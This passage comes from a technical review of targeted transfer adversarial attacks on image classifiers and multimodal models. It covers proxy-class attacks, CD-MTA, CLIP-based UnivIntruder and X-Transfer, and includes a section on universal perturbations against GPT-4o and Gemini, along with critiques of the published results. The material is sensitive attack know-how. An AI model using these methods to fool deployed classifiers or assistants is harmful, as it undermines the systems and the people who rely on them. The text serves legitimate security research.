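4. The attacker perturbs a source image towards the proxy class on the surrogate and submits the result to the victim.

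With $n_i$ images of surrogate class $i$, the matrix entry for victim class $j$ is:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x\in\text{class }i}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_v(x)=j\bigr]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the victim has a class for snakes but none for lizards, and it labels 150 of 250 lizard photographs "snake". The entry is then 0.6, so "lizard" is a promising proxy for "snake".

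Filling in the matrix takes one query per image, and the victim only has to return its top label. Inkawhich and colleagues call this a small number of queries, but their largest test used all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. However, the attacker only has to make these queries once and can then attack any number of images and target classes.

An attacker might not even need the queries, because the strong entries were mostly ones a person would guess (insects and beetles resemble spiders, trains resemble large vehicles) and the pattern hardly changed between victim architectures.

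### Two splits of ImageNet

For their main tests, Inkawhich and colleagues combined ImageNet classes into 30 broad classes, each made from five of the originals. For example, "big cat" combined cougar, lynx, snow leopard, jaguar and tiger. They gave 15 of the broad classes to the surrogates and the other 15 to the victims. In Test 1, the surrogates and the victims both had some dogs, cats and vehicles, but never the same classes. In Test 2, the surrogates got all the dogs, and the victims got the cats and the road vehicles.

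Each attack used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as surrogates, with a budget of 16 and ten iterations. The next table averages over six victims, with about 3,300 source images for each. All the source images came from the victim's classes, and none belonged to the target class.

| Test | Target class | Proxy class | Errors, feature attack (%) | Targeted success, output-layer attack (%) | Targeted success, feature attack (%) |
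|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog (terrier or retriever) | Spaniel | 75.4 | 13.8 | 69.2 |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 75.8 | 6.2 | 65.3 |
| 1 | Snake | Lizard | 69.8 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| 1 | Beetle | Insect | 68.0 | 8.1 | 32.0 |
| 1 | Beetle | Spider | 45.9 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 1 | Large vehicle | Boat | 59.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Train | 60.8 | 8.1 | 44.8 |
| 2 | Spider | Insect | 55.7 | 7.0 | 44.4 |
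| 2 | Mustelids | Monkey | 58.9 | 8.9 | 24.3 |
| 2 | Clothing | Musical instrument | 43.8 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 2 | Large vehicle | Boat | 48.0 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

Across all pairs tested, the feature attack averaged 32.5% in Test 1 and 21.1% in Test 2, where the two sets of classes have less in common. In the small-vehicle attack, the share of images classified as "large vehicle" was twelve times the 5.4% expected if the errors had spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes.

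These averages are for favourable targets, because Inkawhich and colleagues chose the pairs with the strongest entries in the matrix. The eleven pairs in Test 1 cover nine of the victim's 15 classes, and the ten pairs in Test 2 cover seven. No pair targets "computer" or "sports ball", so an attacker can't infer much from the results about targeting those classes.

The output-layer attack is also a weak baseline because it ran for only ten iterations, with cross-entropy loss and without random inputs. A longer run with the logit loss might have narrowed the gap.

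Both sides of each split also came from ImageNet, whose photographs were all collected the same way. The tests therefore change the classes and the individual images but not the general kind of picture.

### Why correspondence is not enough

"Small vehicle" and "boat" both have strong entries for "large vehicle" in Test 1, but using them as proxies puts 65.3% and 2.1% of images in "large vehicle", respectively. The boat attack does affect the victim, causing errors on 59.9% of images. If those errors were spread evenly, 4.3% of images would land in "large vehicle", about twice as many as the attack put there.

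An entry in the matrix gives the victim's response to a whole photograph of a boat, whereas the attack adds faint boat-like patterns to a picture of something else, such as a monkey. In Test 1 the victim has no class for boats, and "large vehicle" may win only because snakes, fungi and computers fit even worse. There is no reason why adding patterns that resemble hulls or sails to the monkey picture should make the victim classify it as "large vehicle". By contrast, cars and lorries share wheels, windows and headlights, so patterns that suggest a small vehicle are also evidence for a large one.

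That explanation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong correspondence is not sufficient for targeted transfer, but they suspect that it is necessary. They didn't attack any pairs with weak correspondence, so this suspicion remains untested.

The attack's success also depends on the source image. With "lizard" as the proxy for "snake", the attack succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. With "insect" as the proxy for "beetle", success ranged from 51% on terriers to 16% on fungi. The best source class differs between proxy-target pairs, so an attacker who can choose the picture would have to find the best class by trial.

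### From ImageNet to Places365

Inkawhich and colleagues used three ImageNet networks as joint surrogates to attack three classifiers trained on Places365, a large dataset of scenes such as churches, bedrooms and campsites. They used 5,000 adversarial examples for each target class. This setup is closer to a realistic private victim than the ImageNet splits are, because ImageNet and Places365 differ in both photographs and classes. However, the source images still came from Places365.

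They tested 20 target classes. Eight had a direct counterpart in ImageNet, such as "carousel" and "barn", and the other twelve needed a proxy.

| Target class in Places365 | ImageNet class used | Targeted success, feature attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | Shoe shop | 80.8 |
| Fountain | Fountain | 71.4 |
| Barn | Barn | 20.9 |
| Campsite | Mountain tent | 59.5 |
| Bedchamber | Four-poster bed | 55.3 |
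| Deep ocean | Coral reef | 37.3 |
| Lighthouse | Beacon | 12.7 |
| Hot spring | Geyser | 6.6 |

The eight classes with a counterpart averaged 43.7%, and the twelve with a proxy averaged 26.4%. If errors were spread evenly across the 365 classes, each class would get less than 0.3%, so even the geyser attack succeeded at more than 20 times the chance rate. Sharing a class name helps less than one might expect. Barns did worse than the average proxy, and ImageNet's "beacon" class worked for only one image in eight, although it consists largely of lighthouses.

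The output-layer attack averaged 10.2% at best and usually stayed below 5%. The feature attack also caused errors on at least 75% of images for every target class, so an attacker who will accept any wrong label has a much easier task.

### Adding queries

An attacker who may query the victim while building the adversarial example can use transfer as a head start. Inkawhich and colleagues first ran the transfer attack for ten iterations. They then switched to the random gradient-free method (RGF), which estimates the victim's hidden gradient by adding small random changes to the image and recording how the loss responds:

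$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{\ell\bigl(f_v(x+\sigma u_i),y_t\bigr)-\ell\bigl(f_v(x),y_t\bigr)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ is a small step, and $q$ is the number of directions tried. The loss depends on the victim's probability for the true target class $y_t$, so the attacker no longer relies on the proxy. However, the victim must return probabilities, while the matrix requires only labels.

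The table gives targeted success in percent after 0, 500 and 1,000 queries per image.

| Target class, proxy class | Queries alone | After output-layer attack | After feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustelids, monkey | 0 / 12 / 30 | 9 / 31 / 55 | 24 / 61 / 81 |
| House cat, spaniel | 0 / 15 / 43 | 5 / 21 / 45 | 22 / 55 / 76 |
| Spider, insect | 0 / 11 / 34 | 7 / 24 / 49 | 44 / 63 / 76 |
| Large vehicle, small vehicle | 0 / 4 / 17 | 6 / 20 / 42 | 65 / 80 / 88 |

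The transfer attack also makes the images it fails on easier to attack with queries. With "monkey" as the proxy for "mustelids", it fails on 76% of images, and 500 queries then move about half of those into the target class. Starting from unperturbed images, 500 queries succeed on only 12%.

Queries also narrow the differences between proxies. Across the eight pairs tested, the feature attack's success rate ranged from 22% to 65% on its own and from 76% to 89% with 1,000 queries. All eight pairs already transferred reasonably well, so it is unclear whether starting from a poor proxy such as "boat" would help the query attack at all.

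The same combination works when the surrogate does share the victim's training data. In the 2020 study, Inkawhich and colleagues used the surrogate's gradient to guide the estimate in the last five of 15 iterations. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, success rose from 57.9% without queries to 70.5% with 100 queries and 92.9% with 2,000. With the output-layer attack as the guide, success rose only from 3.0% to 14.9%.

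Attacking 1,000 images with up to 1,000 queries each could take a million queries, although the attack on each image stops as soon as it succeeds.

### Victims fine-tuned for an unknown task

An attacker can exploit the public model that a victim was fine-tuned from, even without knowing the victim's task. In 2022, Yuanhao Ban and Yinpeng Dong computed a single perturbation that strongly raises the activations in a pretrained network's early layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers least, and the perturbation still caused errors in models fine-tuned for various other tasks.

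Their attack is untargeted. A targeted version is difficult because an attacker who doesn't know the task has no list of labels to choose from. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) proposes a method for this stricter setting.

### CD-MTA: one photograph as the target

A proxy class only approximates the target class. An attacker who has a photograph of the target class can aim at that instead. Gonçalves and colleagues designed CD-MTA, the image-conditioned generator introduced earlier, to work from one such photograph, including for classes and datasets not used in its training. The figures below come from the first version of their paper, dated May 2025. A later version is titled *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks*.

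They argue that a single photograph is a modest requirement, because someone who wants a face recognition system to mistake them for a particular person will usually have a picture of that person. The picture need not come from the training set, since a useful system has to recognise new pictures too.

One encoder turns both the source image and the target photograph into feature maps, $F_s$ and $F_t$. As in AIM, the generator then rescales and shifts the source features by amounts computed from the target photograph, but it normalises the source features first:

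$$F'_s=\gamma(F_t)\,\frac{F_s-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta(F_t)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the source features at each position. The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ also vary with position, so a beak in the upper left of the target photograph affects the upper left of the perturbation. A decoder turns the result into a perturbation, which the generator smooths and clips to the budget.

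Training uses two losses. With $x_t$ for the target photograph, $h_l$ for the surrogate's features at an intermediate layer and $E$ for the generator's own encoder:

$$L_{feat}=1-\cos\bigl(h_l(x'),h_l(x_t)\bigr),\qquad L_{fr}=1-\cos\bigl(E(x'),E(x_t)\bigr),\qquad L=10\,L_{feat}+L_{fr}$$

Neither loss uses class labels or logits. Comparing features with a single photograph usually works badly because the same object appears in different places in different pictures. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that it works here because the perturbation follows the layout of the photograph they compare it with.

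Without $L_{feat}$, the attack fails almost completely. Leaving out $L_{fr}$ usually lowers the success rate on ImageNet by less than three points, though with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DeiT, a transformer, as the victim, it falls from 15.1% to 7.9%. The best surrogate layers were those with a 14 by 14 feature map. Layers closer to the output did worse on new classes, probably because their features are more specific to the classes the surrogate was trained on.

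The training set has 200 ImageNet classes with 325 photographs each, or 65,000 in all. Training takes 50 epochs and 72.5 hours on one Nvidia 3090. Gonçalves and colleagues report 205 hours for GAKer and 277 for CGNC.

All three methods reportedly used 65,000 image pairs per epoch, but the time for CGNC looks doubtful. One CGNC epoch takes 19 times as long as one CD-MTA epoch. In that time, CD-MTA could process about 1.24 million images, close to the size of the full ImageNet training set. If CGNC was timed on the full set, most of the difference in epoch time comes from the amount of data.

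### ImageNet classes the generator has not seen

Gonçalves and colleagues tested the generator on the other 800 ImageNet classes. They trained the baselines on the same 200 classes as the generator. The table gives the targeted success rate in percent at a budget of 16, averaged over the eight victims other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | C-GSP (class label) | CGNC (text) | GAKer (photograph) | CD-MTA (photograph) |
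|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | under 0.1 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | under 0.1 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | under 0.1 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 28.5 |

C-GSP stays at chance because it takes a class number as input and can't learn the meaning of a number that wasn't used in training. Both image-conditioned generators do much better than CGNC, so a photograph provides more information about a new class than a text prompt does, at least after training on only 200 classes.

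The averages combine very different success rates across victims. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA succeeds on 56.9% of images against ResNet-152 but only 7.0% against Inception-v3 and 8.9% against a vision transformer. Against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist the same kind of per-pixel change, its success rate never exceeds 0.6%.

Attacks that can target any class also succeed less often. TTP, which trains a separate generator for each class, averaged 77.5% success over 100 classes when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. CD-MTA, which covers any class, reached 34.6% on the same pair of networks. The two tests used different classes, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of the 43-point gap.

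The 800 classes are new to the generator, but the surrogate was trained on all 1,000 classes, using the same training set as the victims. Gonçalves and colleagues raise this objection to GAKer, whose generator passes the target photograph through the surrogate during the attack. CD-MTA uses the surrogate only in training, so the objection applies to it less directly, but its generator still learned what to match from the features of a surrogate trained to recognise all 800 "unseen" classes.

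They also tested whether the generators still favour the 200 training classes. They made 40,000 adversarial examples aimed at the other 800 classes and counted how many of the misclassified examples the victims assigned to one of the 200. The share was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer and about 20% for random noise. CD-MTA's share was close to that of random noise.

They conclude from this that CD-MTA doesn't overfit to its training classes. But the comparison may make the method look better than it is. Images from successful attacks are never classified as a training class here, so if the count includes them, a higher success rate automatically lowers the share of misclassified images assigned to training classes. For example, if 40% of the misclassified images reached their target and the overall share was 20%, a third of the rest must have been assigned to training classes, which would be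 a clear bias toward those classes.

### Seven other datasets

The tests on other datasets come closer to the strict cross-domain scenario. Gonçalves and colleagues trained the surrogate and the generator on ImageNet, then attacked classifiers of birds, aircraft, cars, everyday objects and house numbers. They took the attack images from each dataset's evaluation set.

The table shows targeted success rates (%) with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate. The figures for birds, aircraft and cars are averages over three victim models, and the others are each for a single victim model. CD-MTA trained without $L_{feat}$ barely learned to reach a target, so its results serve as a measured baseline.

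| Victim's dataset | Classes | One class's even share | GAKer | CD-MTA without $L_{feat}$ | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 16.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 10 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
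| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 10.0 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 15.7 |

The results for birds, aircraft and cars are clear evidence of targeted transfer. On CUB-200, CD-MTA succeeds on 10.8% to 12.8% of images, depending on the victim, compared with 0.5% if predictions were spread evenly over the 200 classes. If the results for different source pictures are roughly independent, an attacker who needs only one image to work could try ten or twenty and expect at least one success.

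The results on the ten-class datasets are much less convincing. The evaluation pairs each source image with a target photograph from a different class, so a perturbation without effect would score well below 10%. CD-MTA does beat the version without $L_{feat}$ on all three datasets. But a perturbation that made the victim misclassify every image, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would score 11.1% without using the target photograph. The STL-10 results (5.8% to 6.7% over the three surrogates) are below that level, the CIFAR-10 results (9.0% to 13.1%) are close to it, and only the SVHN results (15.7% to 19.3%) clearly exceed it.

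CGNC's results illustrate the same problem. It most likely doesn't reach the target classes at all, since it scores 0.5% on CUB-200 for every surrogate and victim. Yet it scores between 8.5% and 10.4% on every ten-class dataset, which looks better than CD-MTA on STL-10. These scores are close to an even share among the classes (0.5% for 200 classes, 10% for ten). An ineffective perturbation would also produce such scores if it were tested on all images, including those of the target class, so CGNC's test images may have differed from those used for the other methods.

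Shared pretraining may explain part of the success on birds, aircraft and cars. Classifiers for such small datasets usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and if these victims did too, they have more in common with the surrogate than the difference in datasets suggests. Some CUB-200 photographs also appear in ImageNet, according to the dataset's creators. The CIFAR victims, however, take images of only 32 by 32 pixels, which leave little room for patterns that the generator learned on full-size photographs.

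Gonçalves and colleagues write that cross-domain attacks were previously possible only in untargeted form. This overlooks the 2021 targeted attacks on Places365, which also used surrogates trained on a different dataset. CD-MTA does not need the correspondence matrix, however, so it also avoids the queries. It is unknown which of the two methods succeeds more often, because they were tested on different victims and target classes.

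Training CD-MTA against VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 at the same time raised its average success rate by about 10 points on the unseen ImageNet classes and by four to five points on birds, aircraft and cars.

### Substitutes for the missing data and their cost

The table lists what each method uses in place of the victim's data and what the attacker must add for a new target class. For the Feature Distribution Attack, the burden is the number of classifiers the attacker has to train.

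| Method | Substitute for the victim's data | Queries to the victim | Cost of a new target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Distribution Attack, shared names | The attacker's own images of classes with the same names | None | Five classifiers for one surrogate |
| Feature Distribution Attack, proxy class | The attacker's own images of a related class | One per image in the matrix, once for all targets | Eight classifiers for the two surrogates in the ImageNet splits, 13 for the three used against Places365 |
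| Proxy class with added queries | The same, plus the victim's probabilities | The matrix, plus up to 5,000 per adversarial image | The same classifiers |
| CD-MTA | An ImageNet surrogate, 65,000 ImageNet photographs and one photograph of the target class | None | One photograph and no training |

Training eight classifiers takes about 4.1 million image presentations, at the 512,000 per classifier used in 2020. An attacker can reuse these classifiers for every target class that has the same proxy. For example, "insect" could be the proxy for both "beetle" and "spider" if one victim had both classes. CD-MTA's generator processes 3.25 million image pairs in training, and the attacker trains it once for all target classes.

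## Using image-text models as surrogates

Image-text models remove the need for a proxy class, which arises only because an ordinary surrogate has a fixed list of outputs. They can compare a picture with any phrase, so an attacker who knows the name of the target class can aim at it directly.

### A classifier for any list of names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length. Training on captioned pictures, mostly from the web, raises the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers it between that picture and the other captions in the batch.

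To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a hen" for each class and picks the phrase closest to the picture. With $u(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $v(c)$ for the embedding of class name $c$:

$$f_s(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\bigl(u(x),\,v(c)\bigr)$$

If a picture has a similarity of 0.31 to "hen", 0.26 to "goose" and 0.14 to "teapot", CLIP returns "hen". With the names of ten vehicles and animals, or of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same network does a different task without further training. One download can therefore replace a separate surrogate for each victim. (CGNC's developers used CLIP only to describe the target class to the generator, not as the surrogate.)

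### How UnivIntruder works

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, which uses CLIP to make one universal perturbation for each target class. The method assumes the attacker knows all the victim's class names and the size of its input images, and has a labelled public dataset, whose images and classes may differ from the victim's. The attack makes no queries to the victim.

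In each step, the attacker:

1. adds the current perturbation to a batch of public images;
2. rotates, shifts, rescales and flips the results at random, and blanks out three random rectangles in each;
3. measures how far, and in which direction, the image's embedding has moved from that of the clean image;
4. compares this movement with the movement in CLIP's text space from the image's own label to each of the victim's class names;
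5. updates the perturbation so that the image moves in the direction of the target class and away from the directions of the others.

Suppose a public image shows a lighthouse and the target class is "hen". The perturbation should move the picture's embedding in the same direction as replacing "lighthouse" with "hen" moves the text's. With $y$ for the public image's label, $\tau$ for the random transformation and $t$ for the target class, the two movements and the loss are:

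$$d_{\delta}=u\bigl(\tau(x+\delta)\bigr)-u(x),\qquad d_c=v(c)-v(y),\qquad L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(d_\delta,\,d_t)}}{\sum_{c}e^{\cos(d_\delta,\,d_c)}}$$

The sum covers all the victim's class names, including the target. Xu and colleagues use movements rather than raw embeddings because a public dataset may have its own peculiarities. If all its pictures are slightly blue, for example, an attack on the raw embeddings would use part of the perturbation to correct the blue, which doesn't help on the victim's images. The tint affects the clean and perturbed embeddings about equally, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes its effect.

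The loss resembles cross-entropy, but as printed it weights the rival classes much more evenly. Cosines lie between -1 and 1, so no rival can have more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. The high temperatures that Weng and colleagues tested also even out the weights, and they improved transfer from most surrogates.

### Success at two budgets

Xu and colleagues report 85 victim models, but their counts for the four datasets add up to 101. The table shows targeted success for one target class per dataset, at a perturbation budget of 32/255.

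| Victim's dataset | Public images used by the attacker | Average success (%) | Best single victim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 96.5 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | ImageNet | 85.8 | 92.1 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-21K without ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 67.1 | 85.1 |

The 85.1% success rate on ImageNet is for MobileNetV2. The same perturbation succeeded on 27.5% of images against one Swin transformer. The target class, "hen", also had the highest average success of five ImageNet targets, at 69.7%, while "Labrador retriever" had the lowest, at 23.0%.

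The perturbation budget of 32/255 is twice the usual one, and the change is often visible. In a survey, ten volunteers who knew the field noticed most of the perturbations at this budget, but at 16/255 they saw nothing unusual in 64.5% of the images. Halving the budget lowered success on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 71.1%, which is still far above CD-MTA's 9% to 13% on the same dataset and budget.

The smaller budget reduces success more on ImageNet. The next table gives average success (%) over seven families of victim model, with "hen" as the target. Within each column, all attacks had the same budget. FFT fine-tunes a finished adversarial example in the surrogate's feature space, and CleanSheet makes a universal perturbation from several surrogates that the attacker trains on the victim's dataset.

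| Attack | Surrogate | 32/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 5.3 |
| Margin correction | ResNet-50 | 40.6 | 5.6 |
| Margin correction | CLIP | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| FFT | ResNet-50 | 65.3 | 16.5 |
| FFT | CLIP | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| CGNC, fine-tuned for "hen" | ResNet-50 | 66.9 | 28.5 |
| CGNC, fine-tuned for "hen" | CLIP | 28.2 | 3.8 |
| CleanSheet | Several, trained on ImageNet | 52.9 | 10.7 |
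| UnivIntruder | CLIP | 69.7 | 30.4 |

The baseline attacks had an advantage over UnivIntruder because their ResNet-50 surrogate was trained on ImageNet, the victim models' own training set. UnivIntruder still matched the best of them to within two or three points, while using one fixed perturbation for all images. At 16/255, CGNC did better against ResNets, VGGs and DenseNets, and UnivIntruder did better against MobileNet, ShuffleNet and the two kinds of transformer.

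When every method uses CLIP as the surrogate, UnivIntruder far outperforms the others, but this comparison probably understates the attacks that optimise one image at a time. For the logit loss from ResNet-50 to DenseNets, Xu and colleagues report 17.0% at 16/255 and only 54.3% at 32/255. Weng and colleagues reported 71.8% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 at 16/255. Xu and colleagues used a single target class and different test images, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

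Xu and colleagues also count how often "hen" appears among the victim's top five labels because, they argue, ImageNet has many similar classes. By this measure, UnivIntruder reaches 68.0% at 16/255. The measure overstates success, at least for Swin, which CGNC with a CLIP surrogate caused to rank "hen" first on only 1.6% of images but in the top five on 51.8%.

The attack succeeded much less often against eight adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with rates between 5.9% and 12.2%. On seven commercial image-search and multimodal services, UnivIntruder averaged 69% success at 16/255, while four earlier attacks averaged 7% to 13%. The success criterion for these services also accepted related categories and answers that named both the original object and the target.

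### Which parts matter

Xu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The table gives the attack's success rate (%) on ImageNet against three families of victim models at the default budget.

| Version | ResNet | VGG | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.6 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| Raw embeddings in place of movements | 66.8 | 45.1 | 48.7 |
| No non-target class names | 20.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 |
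| No random transformations | 2.4 | 0.4 | 6.5 |

The random transformations matter most, as they did for iterative attacks on ordinary surrogates, followed by the non-target names. Without those names, the perturbation can raise its similarity to "hen" by moving towards something many class names share, which also raises the scores of competing classes.

Using movements instead of raw embeddings is meant to compensate for the public dataset. It adds 11 to 21 points on ImageNet, about five to ten on CIFAR-100 and almost nothing on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it helps more when the public dataset is small, which fits the explanation about peculiarities of the data. But none of these tests replaces the public images with the victim's own, so they don't measure how much the attacker's success drops without the victim's images.

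A similar model can replace CLIP. At 32/255, average success on ImageNet was 69.7% with CLIP, 65.0% with ImageBind, which also handles sound and other kinds of input, and 51.5% with SigLIP, which is trained with a different loss.

### The remaining cost

UnivIntruder needs a separate perturbation for each target class. Xu and colleagues use 5,000 steps for each, with 64 images per step. That makes 320,000 image presentations, about a third of what TTP needs for one class. UnivIntruder also uses fewer presentations than CGNC's shared generator for up to about 40 classes. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it would take 320 million, five times as many as CGNC's five generators. These counts ignore differences in network size.

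Using a finished perturbation takes almost no computation, since the attacker only adds it to the image. At one byte per value, a perturbation for a 224 by 224 colour image takes up about 150 kilobytes, and 1,000 of them take up about 150 megabytes. A perturbation can also be the starting point for an attack that queries the victim model and receives only its labels. On ResNet-50 at 16/255, this lowered the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350.

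The attacker must know what the victim's classes are, but the exact wording of their names matters little. Replacing the names with paraphrases, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered success by no more than five points. Adding 1,000 unrelated names to the list of classes also made little difference.

Names fail when CLIP doesn't associate them with a particular appearance. For a classifier of 83 celebrities' faces, Xu and colleagues replaced the text embeddings with embeddings of photographs. One photograph per person worked better than the names, and four per person gave over 90% success on a ResNet-50. Covering all 83 people with four each takes 332 photographs, which in this experiment came from the victim's training set. The public images were also faces, taken from a collection of over 200,000, but they showed other people. This test therefore required data from the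 victim's domain.

### X-Transfer and the choice among many surrogates

Dozens of CLIP encoders are publicly available, with different architectures and training data. Running all of them as an ensemble in every step would take a lot of compute. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) run only a few at a time, using 4, 8 and 16 encoders per step from search spaces of 16, 32 and 64, respectively.

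They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who has to find out which slot machines pay best while playing them. Each encoder $i$ gets a score, and the attack uses the encoders with the highest:

$$\text{score}_i=R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of selections so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has used encoder $i$. The reward $R_i$ is a running average that should be high for encoders the perturbation does not yet fool. The second term favours encoders the attack has used less often. After 1,000 selections, this term is 0.26 for an encoder used 200 times and 0.83 for one used 20 times.

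Sampling from many encoders matters more than how they are selected. In untargeted tests, perturbations made with a single encoder averaged 48.4% success. With 16 encoders to choose from, random selection gave 66.9% and selection by the bandit score gave 69.2%. Random selection thus accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained, although Huang and colleagues call the reward the main reason for the method's success.

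The targeted version maximises the similarity between the perturbed image and a sentence the attacker chooses, and uses no list of non-target names. Huang and colleagues tested ten sentences, including "A great white shark flying over a bridge". They added the sentence to each dataset's class names and counted an attack as successful when the sentence was the closest text to the perturbed image. The table gives the average success rate (%) over nine victim encoders and the ten sentences, at a budget of 12/255. The "All eight" figures also cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and datasets of food, objects and scenes.

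| Encoders in the search space | All eight datasets | ImageNet | Car models | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 75.8 | 50.1 | 44.2 | 98.0 |
| 32 | 79.7 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 98.3 |
| 64 | 80.4 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 98.9 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain these results, since an ordinary photograph will almost never be closest to such a sentence. Doubling the search space from 32 to 64 encoders added less than a point on average, as expected given the diminishing returns of a large ensemble.

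All nine victims were CLIP-type encoders, so the results give little evidence about classifiers trained on a fixed list of labels. Huang and colleagues also tested four models that combine such an encoder with a language model. The captions overlapped only modestly with the target sentences, with average BLEU-4 scores (a measure of shared word sequences, on a scale of 0 to 100) between 11 and 18 for the largest search space, though Huang and colleagues describe the match as close.

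### Universal perturbations for multimodal models

More recent work studies attacks on multimodal models such as GPT-4o, which answer questions about pictures in free text. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use several CLIP-type encoders as surrogates to make one perturbation at 16/255 for each target image, typically with fewer than 20 source images per target.

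With so few images, the optimisation is unstable. Each step draws a random source image, a random crop of it and a random crop of the target picture, so the gradient changes a lot between steps. Lu and colleagues average over $m$ crops of the target. If the crops are independent, this divides their contribution to the gradient's variance by $m$. In practice, one crop is always centred on the region where the surrogate's attention is highest. That crop isn't random, so their proof doesn't strictly cover the method they use.

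They also give more weight to patches of the perturbed image that already resemble part of the target, because forcing every patch to match would mean matching shadows and textures that other images don't have.

The third change reduces the optimisation needed for each new target. Lu and colleagues first learn a starting perturbation from many different targets, and 50 steps from there match or exceed the results of 300 steps without it. The complete attack raised success on images not used in the optimisation by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0 over the strongest universal baseline.

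Attacks built on CLIP-type surrogates work better on some multimodal models than on others. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested four earlier targeted attacks on four open models, and the attacks' average success rates ranged from 1.7% to 15.4%. The best of them, FOA-Attack, which optimises each image separately, succeeded on 28.3% of images against LLaVA-1.5 but on only 3.6% against Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP as its image encoder, so part of it was closely related to the surrogates.

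### What the pretraining data already cover

Xu and colleagues say that their attack needs no access to the victim's dataset, which is true of the data the attacker handles. But the CLIP model they used was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, roughly 1,600 times as many as ImageNet's training set contains. In their threat model, they also assume that CLIP contains the knowledge the victim's task requires.

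All four of their main datasets consist largely of everyday objects, animals and vehicles, which are abundant on the web. An attacker who wants an image classified as "hen" doesn't have to collect pictures of hens, because LAION-2B almost certainly contains many, with captions that name them. The attack could benefit from this coverage even if LAION-2B contains none of the victim's own training photographs. It still depends on a large amount of data, but other people have already collected that data and trained CLIP on it.

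Coverage alone is not enough for a successful attack, since the older methods used the same CLIP model and reached success rates of only 4% to 6% at 16/255. It may still be necessary. The experiment with faces suggests this, because the attacker needed photographs of the people when their names were no use.

The targeted results of X-Transfer leave the same doubt. Huang and colleagues excluded the victims' encoders from the search spaces, but not other encoders with the same pretraining data. In the largest space, four of the nine victims shared a named pretraining dataset with at least one surrogate. For instance, one victim was an EVA-CLIP encoder trained on LAION-2B, and the surrogates included a larger version trained on the same dataset. The other five victims were OpenAI's encoders, whose training set is private but also comes from the web. The victims tested on traffic signs were general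 encoders too. They matched pictures to descriptions of signs with no training on that task, so those results don't show transfer to a model specialised for that domain.

The source images, by comparison, matter little. When Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with MS-COCO as the source of images, the average untargeted success rate fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. They also made perturbations with four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite and aerial pictures. These perturbations looked like aerial views whether the source images came from ImageNet or from the aerial dataset, so the surrogate's training data evidently shaped them more than the source images did.

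That experiment has illustrations but no success rates, and its surrogates had already learned from the specialised domain, so it can't show whether a general CLIP model would work against a satellite-image classifier. A direct test would use a general CLIP model, then one fine-tuned on scans, to attack a classifier trained from scratch on similar scans from one hospital, or on other pictures that are rare on the web. The difference between the two success rates would measure how much domain data still helps the attacker.
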